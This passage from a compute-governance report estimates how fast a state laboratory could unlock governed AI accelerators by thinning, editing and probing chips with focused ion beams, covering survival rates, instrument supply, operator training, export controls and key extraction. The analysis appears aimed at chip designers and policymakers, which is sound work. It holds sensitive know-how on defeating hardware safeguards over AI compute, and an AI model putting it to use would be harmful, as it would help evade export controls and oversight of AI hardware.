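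Reports from 2026 describe work on a larger scale. Schräer's *China* (2026) describes videos of a professionally organised workshop that turns GeForce RTX 5090 gaming cards into AI accelerators. Workers remove the cooler, unsolder the graphics processor and its memory, move them to custom boards and fit a compact cooler suited to servers. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* reports that part of the work is automated. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), which summarises a Tom's Hardware article, gives an estimated rate of thousands of cards a day.

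That estimate rests on leaked footage and could be far too high. But even 1,000 a day would be 7,000 a week, about 45 times the output of the base-case laboratory. The comparison is fairly close, because the RTX 5090's die is nearly as large as the H100's and also produces hundreds of watts of heat. The repair trade is good evidence against Nvidia's statement to Reuters that using restricted products without its approved support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically".

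The repair trade supports the base case's assumptions about handling and testing, but it is not evidence of an ability to work inside the silicon. The services that Reuters lists are software testing, fan repair, diagnosis and repair of faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacement of broken parts. The card converters move complete packages from one board to another. The solder balls under a package are a fraction of a millimetre across, whereas the finest wiring in the chip measures tens of nanometres, around ten thousand times smaller. A shop can do this work without a FIB or anyone who can use one, so the trade provides no evidence of how many dies would survive thinning or how long an edit would take.

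### Months of service

An unlocked accelerator has to keep working as its load rises and falls. These changes in load change its temperature, and each temperature change flexes a thinned die and strains its joints.

Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia processor generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. If failures came at a steady rate, roughly 0.4% to 1% of untreated chips would fail each week. With 154 newly unlocked chips a week, the state's working stock would then level off at between 16,000 and 40,000. That estimate is too low for untreated chips, because many of the faults are in fans and boards that a repair shop can fix. It may be too high for treated chips, because nobody can repair a cracked die. If treatment halved the working life, the stock would level off at between 8,000 and 20,000.

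An unlocked chip would be worth having even if opening it shortened its life. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China by June 2026, to as much as $82,000. Buyers who pay that much for old hardware would probably accept an unlocked chip that lasted a year.

Frequent failures do more harm in a large training run, where a fault in a few machines can delay the whole job. In a cluster of 10,000 chips that each last two to five years on average, between 5 and 14 would fail every day. Halving the chips' average life would raise that to between 11 and 27, or about one an hour at worst. The operators would have to save their progress often and keep spare chips ready, which would also have to come from the laboratory.

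## Editing and probing a chip: time per job and rate of loss

The base case assumed that editing or probing a chip takes 4 hours of a specialist's time and about 4 hours on an instrument, and that 80% of chips survive. Chip companies routinely edit and probe their own products, so there is some evidence on times and losses, but most of it comes from chips that are older or simpler than an AI accelerator, and companies rarely publish their failures.

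### How chipmakers use circuit edits

New chips often come back from the factory with a mistake in the wiring. To correct it, the manufacturer needs another production run with new masks (the stencils used to print each layer of a chip). According to *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), an application note from EAG Laboratories, which sells circuit edits, a new run costs $5 million to $10 million and takes six to eight weeks. A circuit edit lets engineers try the correction on a finished chip first, for hundreds or thousands of dollars.

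The operator lines up an image of the chip with the designer's layout file, a map of every wire and transistor. The FIB's beam, usually of gallium ions, then removes material until it reaches the target. Gases released near the surface either speed up removal or deposit metal or insulator where the beam strikes. The operator can therefore cut one connection and build another before resealing the chip. According to *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), a conference tutorial, edited chips can go into working systems, and many simple edits produce a chip that behaves essentially as the corrected product will.

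Once an edit has worked, the laboratory can repeat it on more chips to give programmers, testers and customers samples before the factory delivers the corrected version. EAG Laboratories mentions hundreds of copies. This is the closest commercial parallel to exploitation, because the operator already knows which change to make. However, a state would have to edit thousands of chips, while a chipmaker can stop after a few hundred, when the corrected chips arrive.

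### Success rates by chip generation

Manufacturers name each generation of chips after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The names no longer match any dimension on the chip, and Intel's 10 nm generation has about the same transistor density as TSMC's 7 nm generation. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's accelerators, and the H100 and Blackwell both belong to its 5 nm generation.

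Niles and Kee (2010) reported the highest published success rate, which is also the oldest, in *Success! Case Studies of 90+% Yield for 65nm/40nm Full-Thickness Backside Circuit Edit*. Their yields were above 90% on flip chips made by their employer, Avago. They did not thin the chips first, and the designs included features at the contact level that made editing easier. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many chips were edited. Nine successes in ten attempts, for example, would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 56% to more than 99%.

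*Strategies to Improve the Yield in Plasma Focused Ion Beam Circuit Editing* (Novel, Demenev and Ferrario, 2024), from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, reports a similar figure. The researchers recovered about 90% of the defective channels in a set of custom chips, and they recommend editing as a substitute for remaking chips in small production runs. Their figure is per channel, so if a chip needs several repairs and each succeeds 90% of the time, fewer than 90% of such chips will be fully repaired.

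For newer generations, the literature offers individual successes without rates:

- At 10 nm, Greenzweig, Livengood and colleagues, in *Cs Ion Coldbeam Suitability for Circuit Edit and Additional Nanomachining Applications*, reported in 2019 the first edits with a beam of caesium ions, on Intel processors.
- At 12 nm, *FinFET Transistor Output Drive Performance Modification by Focused Ion Beam* (2020) describes engineers who cured a timing fault by trimming away half of a circuit that was driving its signal too strongly. They had to refine existing techniques and develop new ones.
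- At 7 nm, EAG Laboratories reported successful edits in 2020 for customers who were still developing their products.
- Also at 7 nm, *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022) presents a completed edit, along with tests in which the procedure caused only a minor electrical shift in the components.

EAG's claims are weaker than they look. In its note, EAG promises edits "in a matter of hours", but the same phrase appears in Electronic Design's *FIB Circuit Edit Becomes Increasingly Valuable in Advanced Node Design*, an article written when 20 nm chips were new, so the estimate was probably not measured at 7 nm. The figure of hundreds of copies refers to the service in general, and EAG adds that an edit on the newest chips is possible only if the operator can find a spot with suitable geometry and enough clearance.

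Nobody appears to have published a success rate for edits at 5 nm or below. The contents list of ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025), a leading conference in the field, includes a paper on circuit editing, but it concerns package-level wiring. Such edits may still succeed. Haimson's *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow* presents work on advanced chips at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, and companies have good commercial reasons to keep their results private.

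Akerson (2023), in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, warns newcomers that nobody has a 100% success rate, "not even 'expert' practitioners". Akerson works for Thermo Fisher, which sells the instruments and would benefit if the work seemed more reliable, so the admission is easy to believe. But it doesn't narrow down the success rate, which could be 95% or 40%.

### How far the evidence applies to an attacker

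An attacker may have to reconstruct the layout file that a chipmaker already has. *Hardware Security Evaluation of MAX 10 FPGA* (2019) examined a 55 nm programmable chip from the outside. One block contained about 60,000 gates, the basic units of logic, and according to the paper, reverse engineering it would probably be "quite challenging". The circuit that checks a licence would be a tiny part of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but the attacker would have to find it.

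Most of that difficulty lies in identifying the right area of the chip. Every chip of a model has the same layout, so a state needs to map that area only once, and a spy inside the design company or the factory could supply the layout file. Software may also make it easier to reconstruct the circuit. At a 2023 user-group meeting reported in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis, engineers discussed tools that would build circuit diagrams from incomplete layout data, and one participant thought these could lead to quick reverse engineering, possibly with AI.

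A reconstructed map could still reduce the weekly output. If the map is slightly wrong, or the operator cannot align it accurately with each new chip, the beam will sometimes land in the wrong place. On a design with fine wiring, a small error may cut something the chip needs to work.

A chipmaker can also choose a different edit if the obvious spot is hard to reach, because the designer can often suggest another change that tests the same correction. An attacker has to work wherever the defender put the control, and the defender can pick an awkward spot or use many spots at once. Avago's yields come from edits that the chip's designer wanted to succeed, whereas the designer of a governed chip would want an attacker's edits to fail.

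The attacker also needs an edited chip to run for months at full power, whereas a chipmaker needs it only to pass a brief test. Some edits that pass such a test would fail during those months, and the attacker would have to count them as losses.

As with thinning, the state would benefit from repeating the same job. A commercial laboratory gets a new chip and a new problem with almost every job, and spends much of its time planning. If the state had the layout file and a convenient target, a survival rate of 80% seems reasonable. If it lacked the file and the chip were 5 nm, a rate below 50% would not be surprising, at least in the first months. Both figures are guesses, since no published measurement covers either situation.

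### Why finer features need weaker beams

At 30 kiloelectronvolts (keV), a common setting, a FIB's gallium ions penetrate roughly 30 nanometres into silicon and disturb the material there. At 5 keV they penetrate about 10 nanometres. Since about 2011 the most advanced chips have used FinFETs, transistors in which current flows through a thin upright fin of silicon. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* explains that FinFETs are easier to disturb than older, flat transistors because their insulating layers are thinner.

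Lower-energy beams also help operators find the right place. Before cutting, the operator has to uncover some of the chip's structures and match them to the layout file. At 30 keV a wide opening would risk damage, so the operator has to keep it narrow and can see few landmarks. At 5 keV the operator can safely open a wider window.

Weaker beams usually give poorer images, so the 2022 study of 7 nm chips used a 5 keV beam to approach the transistors and a 30 keV beam to make the change. Another solution is to use caesium instead of gallium. Greenzweig and colleagues wrote that gallium instruments were losing critical capability on Intel's 10 and 7 nm generations because they could no longer cut finely enough or produce sharp enough images. A caesium source produces a tighter beam by cooling its atoms with lasers before turning them into ions.

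Instrument makers have reduced the beam's current as well as its energy. Akerson told Wong (2022), in *Circuit Editing Evolves to Meet Semiconductor Needs*, that many instruments worked at 1.2 picoamps, while Thermo Fisher's newest could work at 0.33. A lower current removes material more slowly and is easier to control. If the removal rate is proportional to the current, a cut at 0.33 picoamps takes about 3.6 times as long as one at 1.2.

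Only the finest cuts need such a weak beam, so a whole job would slow down by less than a factor of 3.6. If every instrument hour in the base case did stretch by that much, an average start would need 14.5 instrument hours instead of 4. The 20 instruments could then handle only about 115 starts a week, and they would replace the specialists as the bottleneck. With the base case's staff, instruments become the bottleneck once an average start needs more than about 7.5 instrument hours. An analyst who knows the base case only for older chips could therefore misidentify the bottleneck.

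### Power wiring on the back of the chip

The back of an H100's die is plain silicon, so a laboratory can reach the transistors from behind without crossing any wires. Chipmakers have begun to move the power wiring to the back, which leaves more room for signals on the front and reduces voltage loss. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) explains that the metal on the back blocks the infrared light engineers use to see through silicon and obstructs a focused ion beam (FIB).

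Thinning such a chip from the back would destroy its power connections, according to Thermo Fisher Scientific. The transistors' heat also has to leave through the metal on the back, and Electronics360 warns that opening this metal can create new hot spots. Engineers can tolerate hot spots during a brief test, but an unlocked accelerator would have to run at full power with them.

In an August 2023 issue of Electronic Device Failure Analysis, Chuan Zhang of Nvidia summarised an industry roadmap which predicted that power rails on the back of the die would be the greatest challenge yet for circuit editing. *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026) reports that practitioners at a 75-person meeting in 2025 still regarded backside power as disruptive and were rethinking their methods.

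Approaching the chip from the front instead is not easy. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) notes that most high-performance chips will have more than ten layers of wiring on the front, with most local connections in the lowest layers. A FIB can reach those connections unobstructed in only a few places. The paper proposes finding these places with the chipmaker's design data and simulations, which an attacker might not have.

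These obstacles can be overcome, at least by the manufacturer. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes a working procedure at Intel for locating faults in such chips. *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices* (Kirby and Gu) explains that laboratories can strip away layers from either side with a FIB and then measure signals with an electron beam while the chip is powered. But locating a fault in a chip with power wiring on the back is much easier than editing such a chip, because the edited chip must go back into a server, while one examined for faults can be thrown away.

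Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that Intel has started producing chips with power wiring on the back and that Samsung plans to follow. TSMC's first such process, A16, is aimed at AI chips and was due to enter volume production in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). Ansari cites an estimate that locks on the chip would not be widespread before 2032. By then many new accelerators will probably have their power wiring on the back, which would make them much harder to enter than the chips used for the edits that engineers published between 2010 and 2022.

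### What an attacker could gain by probing

Probing helps only if the chip contains a secret worth reading. Under offline licensing with digital signatures, it may not, because the key that produces signatures never leaves the authority. A state that read every value stored in the chip still could not issue itself a licence. It could under a simpler scheme in which the chip and the authority hold the same secret.

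A location check is different, because the chip signs its replies and so must store a secret key. Reading this key may help, depending on whether other chips share it and whether the chip survives the reading.

| | The reading destroys the chip | The chip keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Many chips share the secret | The state loses a few chips and gains a class break | The state gains a class break and keeps its chips |
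| Each chip has its own secret | The state learns the key of a chip it can no longer use | The state has a per-chip attack |

Destroying a chip to read its secret key is therefore a serious threat when many chips share that key, but almost no threat when each chip has its own. A state that extracted a unique key this way could use it to answer location checks as if it were that chip, but it would no longer have a working chip to hide.

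Shared secrets can enter a design by accident. At the 2025 user-group meeting, engineers complained that security firmware made it hard to analyse faulty chips, and they debated "controlled override paths" that would let analysts bypass it. If every chip of a model stored and accepted the same override code, a laboratory could sacrifice one chip to learn the code and then use it on the rest.

### Published times for probing

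The clearest figures on the time and number of chips needed for destructive reading come from the security company IOActive. In *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) extracted data from the permanent memory of a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, a cheap 40 nm chip for small devices. They estimated that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the attack on test chips, then one to two days for each target. The team's research paper, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), divides the work on each target into a day of preparation and a few hours on a focused ion beam (FIB) machine. One target chip is enough in theory, but they expected a real attacker to obtain several in case one was damaged.

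A university laboratory rents out a FIB for about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator. The instrument time for one microcontroller would therefore cost between several hundred and a few thousand dollars. The research paper estimates that an older method, which examines the stored bits almost one at a time, would cost more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key. The memory's supplier had advertised its contents as "virtually impossible" to detect by physical attack. An estimate of an attack's cost holds only for the methods considered, and here a technique that failure analysts already used cut the cost at least a hundredfold.

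Some measurements on live chips have been quick. In *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020), researchers used a laser to read registers, the small storage cells that hold the values a chip is working on. Reading 16 registers took 2.67 minutes, so 256 would take about 43 minutes. The paper estimates that an attacker who does not know the layout would need about 24 hours of instrument time, costing $7,200. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) reports several hours to a few days of work on a training device, which is a chip of the same type that the attacker controls. The equipment costs roughly $100,000 to $1 million.

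If each chip in the fleet has a unique key, the number of instruments the laboratory needs depends heavily on whether a chip takes 43 minutes or 24 hours. In the base case, about 203 chips a week reach the editing or probing stage. At 43 minutes each, they would take about 145 hours, which two laser instruments running 84 hours a week could handle, though setup time might require a third. At 24 hours each, the laboratory would need 58 instruments. The shorter time is the better guide to exploitation because the key is in the same position in every chip of a model, so the attacker has to find it only once.

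The 2021 study also found that a flip chip with its silicon exposed needed no preparation. An accelerator's silicon faces its cooler in the same way, so a laboratory that could read it without preparation would avoid thinning, which takes many hours and risks damaging the die.

All these demonstrations used chips much simpler than an accelerator. The Raspberry Pi microcontroller's die covers 5.5 square millimetres, about a 150th of the H100's main die, and is several generations older. According to Kirby and Gu, laser methods can narrow a signal down to an area hundreds of nanometres across. On a recent chip, that area can hold many transistors, and finding a single one takes an electron beam with about ten times the resolution. Sharper laser methods exist, but they use light that silicon absorbs, so the laboratory would have to thin the chip after all.

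Phone processors are a closer comparison, since they also combine many functions and are made with an advanced process. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices*, a 2021 survey, found that methods that require opening the chip had worked on simpler systems but had seen little use in publicly known attacks on phone processors. This may be partly because phones have software flaws that are easier to exploit. Intelligence agencies would also have no reason to publish a successful attack.

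Destructive measurement works on chips with transistors as small as an accelerator's. At the 2023 conference, engineers showed electrical measurements of individual transistors on 5 nm chips, and successful results on a 3 nm chip, after stripping off the wiring above the transistors. If governed chips share a secret, the designer should therefore assume that a state that owns some of them will eventually read it. Reading a different secret from each of thousands of live accelerators is much harder, and no published work comes close to doing so.

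### Effect on weekly output

The table shows the base case with these figures substituted and all other values unchanged. Instrument time changes with editing time unless otherwise stated in the row.

| Change to the base case | Origin of the new value | Working chips per week |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Assumed | 154 |
| 90% survive editing instead of 80% | Borrowed: Niles and Kee, on 65 and 40 nm chips | 167 |
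| 50% survive editing | Assumed | 108 |
| 20% survive editing | Assumed | 50 |
| Editing takes 8 hours instead of 4 | Borrowed: a day per chip, the lower estimate of Zonenberg and colleagues | 106 |
| Editing takes 16 hours | Borrowed: two days per chip, their upper estimate | 65 |
| 14.5 instrument hours per start, staff time unchanged | Borrowed: the ratio of beam currents in Wong's interview, applied to all instrument time | 79 |
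| 16 hours and 50% survival together | Mixed | 43 |

The times from Zonenberg and colleagues are for reading a microcontroller, not editing an accelerator, so they only illustrate skilled FIB work on one chip after another. An edit on a 5 nm chip could take longer, or it could be quicker because their estimate includes preparation that the base case counts as part of opening the chip.

Even so, the longer times and heavier losses reduce output by less than a factor of four. If the last row is combined with the harshest values for opening and reassembly (15 hours to open a chip, 70% surviving that stage and 80% surviving the return to service), the laboratory's output falls to about 18 working chips a week, or roughly 960 a year.

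Low survival reduces the total number of working chips more than it reduces the number produced each week. If only 20% of chips survive editing, the specialists spend less time on reassembly and can start about 290 chips a week. They would process a fleet of 10,000 governed chips in about 34 weeks and end up with 1,710 working chips.

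## Instruments and specialists: how large a laboratory could become

The outputs calculated so far are based on an assumed 20 instruments and 60 specialists. A rich state could afford many more of each, but it might not find enough suitable instruments or people who know how to use them.

### Common microscopes and specialised editors

Most FIBs are part of a FIB-SEM, which pairs the ion beam with a scanning electron microscope so that the operator can watch the cut. Chip factories and materials scientists use FIB-SEMs mainly to cut cross-sections and to carve out thin slices for other microscopes. FIB-SEMs are common, and Thermo Fisher Scientific's general-purpose Helios line had more than 1,000 systems worldwide, according to the company's datasheet *Centrios Circuit Edit System* (2020).

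A system built for circuit edits also needs a beam that stays sharp at very low current, nozzles for several gases, and software that lines up the image with the layout file. Thermo Fisher Scientific, apparently the main maker, sells two models. It recommends the Centrios for chips of the 14 nm generation and older, and the Centrios HX for those below 7 nm. The HX resolves details of 2.5 nm, compared with 3.5 nm for the Centrios, according to the company's *Semiconductor circuit edit and circuit prototyping*. The HX dates only from February 2022, when Hall (2022) reported its launch in *Thermo Scientific Centrios HX offers precise circuit edit solution for fast prototyping*. By the maker's classification, an H100 would need an HX. Nobody appears to have published how many HX systems exist.

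One alternative is to edit the chip from the back. Xia, Notte and Goetze tried this in *Backside circuit edit with gas assisted etching*, using an instrument that has several kinds of ion beam and is made by their employer, ZEISS. Another is to use neon beams. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports that these have cut trenches as narrow as 14 nanometres, with no more damage to nearby circuits than gallium causes.

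A maker's classification is also only a guide. EAG Laboratories announced its 7 nm edits about 18 months before the HX came out, so it presumably used older equipment. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, had dedicated chip-editing machines with the same type of ion column as the Centrios and almost the same range of energies and currents. Yet *FEI FIB/SEM Failure Analysis* (Shul, Rye and colleagues, 2019) described those machines as having "45 nm capability" and listed work below 45 nm as a concern. Sandia may have had no need to edit newer chips, but a state laboratory can evidently own good instruments and still be several chip generations behind the best commercial operators.

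### Price, supply and hours of use

Thermo Fisher's product page lists neither a price nor a delivery time for the Centrios systems. Heritage Global Partners, an auction house, published an old manufacturer's quotation of about $1.9 million for a Helios FIB-SEM. Silicon Semiconductor's *DCG Wins Multimillion-Dollar Contract For 20nm Process* reports that a large chipmaker signed a "multi-million dollar" contract for a dedicated editor. A current system might cost $3 million to $6 million, a guess based on those two figures. Twenty would cost $60 million to $120 million, which would not deter a state.

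Supply is a tighter limit than money. QYResearch's *FIB-SEM System* (2025) puts world sales of FIB-SEMs at $626 million in 2024, and Market Glass' *FIB-SEM Systems* puts them at $583 million. At the quoted price of $1.9 million each, that is a little over 300 instruments a year. Market Glass' forecast for China implies sales there of about $98 million in 2024, or about 50 instruments. The true numbers are probably higher, because many models cost less than the quoted one, but only a small share will be able to edit advanced chips. An order for 20 advanced editors would therefore attract the maker's attention. An order for 100 would be about twice the number of FIB-SEMs of all kinds that Chinese buyers purchase in a year.

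The base case assumed that each instrument is usable for 84 hours a week. There seem to be no public uptime figures for circuit-edit systems to check this against. The Centrios datasheet lists an ion source life of 1,000 hours. At 84 hours a week, each instrument would use up a source in about 12 weeks, and 20 instruments would need nearly 90 new sources a year. A state under embargo would have to stockpile them, smuggle them or learn to make them.

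A secret laboratory would also have to do without the manufacturer's engineers. Shul and colleagues noted that one of Sandia's newer FIB-SEMs was not meeting its specifications, and asked for a way to upgrade instruments without connecting them to a network. Sandia could take such problems to the manufacturer. Without that help, a secret laboratory might get 42 usable hours a week from each instrument instead of 84. That would barely affect the base case, where the number of specialists limits output, but it would matter in a laboratory with plenty of staff.

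### Export controls and Chinese-made instruments

The United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment in December 2024. Thompson Hine's *BIS Seeks to Further Strengthen Export Controls Targeting China's Advanced Semiconductor Industry*, a law firm's summary, lists tools for etching, deposition, lithography, ion implantation, annealing, inspection and cleaning. It doesn't name circuit-edit systems, but the wording for one of those groups or restrictions on particular buyers could still cover them. Companies had until the end of 2024 to comply with most of the changes to the equipment entries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), and instruments that reached China earlier are still there.

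*Classification Details* reproduces another entry on the US control list, which covers electron microscopes that photograph a whole chip in precisely aligned tiles. An attacker without the layout file would want such a microscope to reconstruct the layout. That work is part of identification, so one or two microscopes would be enough, and the control would do little to slow exploitation.

Chinese laboratories already have some experience with imported instruments. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Dual-beam focused ion beam system(FIB)* describes a ZEISS FIB-SEM that the university offers for several uses, including repairing chip circuits. The page does not specify which generations of chip this covers.

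The Chinese company CIQTEK makes its own FIB-SEM, the DB550. The chip examples in JH Technologies' *Brochure DB550* (2025) are from the 28 nm generation. CIQTEK has since reported using the instrument to cut slices from 5 nm chips without damaging the transistors' fins or the crystal. *CIQTEK FIB-SEM DB550*, a page by the British distributor SciMed, lists circuit edit among the applications.

The 5 nm result is good evidence that a Chinese ion beam can cut cleanly at the scale of an H100's transistors. It is weak evidence that the beam could edit a chip, because a sample cut for a microscope doesn't have to work afterwards. For editing, CIQTEK would still need the gases, the layout software and a very weak, sharp beam. It may not be far from such a system, though, because Thermo Fisher built the Centrios on its general-purpose Helios platform and CIQTEK could develop the DB550 in the same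 way. With state funding, three to five years seems a reasonable guess for developing a Chinese system that can edit 5 nm chips.

### Operators

Akerson tells beginners that becoming an expert takes time and practice, but does not say how much. The work requires two main skills, handling the ion beam and using the gases, and some knowledge of chip layout. In Akerson's view, someone with one of these skills can learn the other fairly easily. That helps a state, because every FIB-SEM already has operators who understand ion beams. If Chinese buyers had bought 50 instruments a year for ten years, China would have at least 500 such operators.

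EAG credits recent progress to teams with thousands of hours of circuit-editing experience. A specialist with 30 productive hours a week would need about 67 weeks to log 2,000 hours, so training someone to take on any edit would plausibly take one to two years. An operator who only has to repeat one known edit could learn much faster. At 4 hours per edit, 100 practice edits would take about 13 weeks. Three to six months of training might be enough for exploitation, although trainees would ruin more chips than experts would.

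The number of people who regularly edit advanced chips is probably in the hundreds worldwide, but that is a guess. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* calls circuit edit a "highly specialized laboratory technique". The circuit-edit session at the field's main conference had one paper in 2024, about removing layers over a large area (ASM International, *FIB Circuit Edit*, 2024), and one in 2025 (ASM International, *FIB Circuit Analysis & Edit*, 2025). The industry's roadmap for all of failure analysis relies on just over 50 volunteer experts from more than 30 companies (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2025). However, conference papers undercount the people who edit chips, because chip companies rarely publish their edits.

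In the base case, editing takes up 45% of specialist time, so only 27 of the 60 specialists need to be able to edit. The others polish, solder and test, and the state could recruit many of them from the repair trade. The assumed 84 usable hours a week on each instrument are roughly equal to two eight-hour shifts, five days a week (80 hours). Keeping one instrument busy for those 84 hours takes about 2.5 editors. A third shift would help only if technicians could fit the maintenance into the weekend.

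Editors can also train others. Suppose a state starts with ten, and each editor trains two more at a time. Ten become 30, then 90, then 270. The state reaches 270 after a year and a half if each round takes six months, or after four and a half years if each takes 18 months. Editors unlock fewer chips while they teach.

### What automation could change

According to EAG, FIB tools are not fully automated, and much depends on the operator's experience. EAG gives the example of end-point detection, which means knowing when the beam has cut through one layer and should stop before it damages the next. This takes judgement and knowledge of the chip's materials.

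An unlocking laboratory would repeat one known edit, much as a factory does, so its work should be easier to automate than EAG's varied jobs. Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Sample Prep User Group* (2026) reports that engineers at a 2025 meeting on sample preparation agreed that AI was most practical in high-volume manufacturing, mainly for recognising layers in images, and less so for unique, low-volume jobs.

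The chips would differ when they reached the beam, because polishing leaves each die slightly different in thickness and warp. The beam also removes the crystals in copper wiring unevenly. An automated system would therefore have to find its position on each chip and decide when to stop, rather than just replay the first successful edit.

Software for those two tasks is at an early stage. According to *ISTFA 2023 Focused Ion Beam (FIB) User Group* in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, engineers identified end-point detection and feature recognition during edits as possible uses for machine vision. Haimson showed them a related tool that learned to spot faults in memory cells from about 20 images of normal cells. A laboratory that had edited a few hundred chips would have far more images.

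A year later the same group discussed AI that would plan edits by simulating them. Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2024 Focused Ion Beam (FIB) User Group* (2025) notes that such a tool would need confidential circuit data, which may be available only inside design companies. Lacking this data would hamper a state's identification work much more than its exploitation work.

The best evidence on automated FIB work concerns the extremely thin slices used in transmission electron microscopes. Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Focused Ion Beam (FIB) User Group* (2026) describes a poll in which most respondents prepared these slices by hand or with partial automation, and very few had tried a fully automated process. In a blind comparison, automated and manual slices were similar in quality. But on repeating structures, the automated process often took longer because it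 stopped for extra images and checks.

Automating the edits would help a laboratory that is short of specialists, even if each edit took longer. If automation cut the specialist's time per edit from 4 hours to 24 minutes but raised instrument time by half, the base-case staff could start 378 chips a week. The instruments could handle only 280, so output would rise from 154 working chips a week to 192. If automated edits took no more instrument time than manual ones, output would rise to 259. Either way, more than 90% of the remaining specialist time would go to opening chips and returning them to service, so further gains would have to come from those stages or from more instruments.

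Other recent automation is for measuring chips, which don't have to work afterwards. *A Step Toward Automation in Failure Analysis* (Limbecker, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries that combines slice-by-slice FIB-SEM imaging with AI to analyse failures in bulk. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Thermo Fisher’s Helios MX1 Brings True 3D Insight Into the Fab* presents an instrument whose argon beam removes material up to 20 times as fast as gallium, and whose software assembles the images without an expert. That speed suits bulk removal but would be of little use for the delicate final cuts of an edit.

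AI agents, which are language models that can operate software and equipment, have started to run scientific instruments as well. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, used them to run an atomic force microscope, which traces a surface with a fine tip. *EAA* (2026) applies them to synchrotrons, large machines that produce intense X-rays for research. Many jobs there involve looking at an image and deciding what to do next, and the paper presents models that can interpret images as an effective way to do them. End-point detection is also this kind of decision. By November 2026, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) had described teams of people and agents that carry out X-ray experiments.

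None of this work covers circuit edits. An agent can usually repeat a poor X-ray measurement, but an agent that cuts too deep ruins the chip. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes a problem that would also arise in editing: the instrument may be in a condition the agent has no model of, and the agent may not know what its last action did. Still, repeating one edit is a much narrower job than running varied experiments, and a state could sacrifice a few hundred chips to get it right. Automating a known edit within a few years is plausible.

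### Three laboratories

The table shows three possible laboratories. The numbers of instruments and specialists are assumptions informed by the evidence above. The first output column uses the base case's hours and survival rates. The last column uses the harshest values from the earlier tables: 15 hours to open a chip, 16 hours to edit it, and survival rates of 70%, 50% and 80% at the three stages.

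| Case | Instruments | Specialists (of whom editors) | Time to build | Working chips per week, base-case values | Working chips per week, harshest values |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 4 | 15 (7) | 6 to 12 months | 38 | 5 |
| Middle | 20 | 60 (27) | About 2 years | 154 | 18 |
| High | 100 | 560 (250) | About 5 years | 1,440 | 170 |

In the low case, the state cannot buy advanced editors and gathers the few that its chip companies and research institutes already own. Sandia had about this much equipment. Seven editors need few enough specialists that the state could recruit them from existing staff, so the laboratory could open as soon as the state had moved the instruments and agreed on a procedure. It would be a natural place to search for a workable attack, whatever the state planned to build later.

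In the middle case, which is the base case, the state buys some of its 20 instruments through front companies, takes others from domestic firms, and may adapt a few general-purpose FIB-SEMs. The two-year timeline allows one year for orders and deliveries, which is a guess, and another for installing the instruments and tuning the process on practice chips. Training would fit into the same period, since ten experts could train enough editors in one round. Strict enforcement of export controls could reduce this case to the low one.

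The high case requires a domestic supplier, because foreign makers would notice orders for 100 advanced editors and their governments could block the sales. Most of the five years is the time a company like CIQTEK would need to develop a suitable system and build it in quantity. A staff of 560 specialists could handle 2,100 starts a week, the same number as the instruments. Given the thinning times estimated earlier, the laboratory would also need 150 to 375 polishing machines. The high case stops at 100 editors because a laboratory ten times larger would need 1,000, which is about three years of the world's current output of FIB-SEMs of every kind.

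Five years is also long enough for the chips to change. The 2023 industry roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis called for better infrared imaging, gas control and positioning in the next generation of instruments, as chipmakers move power wiring to the back of the die. By the time a state finished 100 instruments designed around the H100, new governed chips might be built differently.

Automation would change the high case's staffing more than its schedule. If each edit took 24 minutes of a specialist's time and no extra instrument time, the laboratory could deliver the same 1,440 chips a week with about 330 specialists, of whom only 25 would be editors. The state would no longer have to train hundreds of people in a rare skill, but it would still have to wait for the instruments.

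## Chip designs that multiply the work

The outputs calculated for the three laboratories assume that one edit unlocks one chip. If a chip needed a thousand edits, a state might make each one successfully and still unlock very few chips. A designer can therefore lower throughput by requiring many edits per chip, without making any single edit impossible.

### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie's September 2025 proposal, the most detailed of this kind, applies offline licensing separately in each of thousands of security blocks. Each block has its own usage allowance and controls a small but necessary circuit, such as a switch that sends data left or right. When the allowance runs out, the block stops that circuit.

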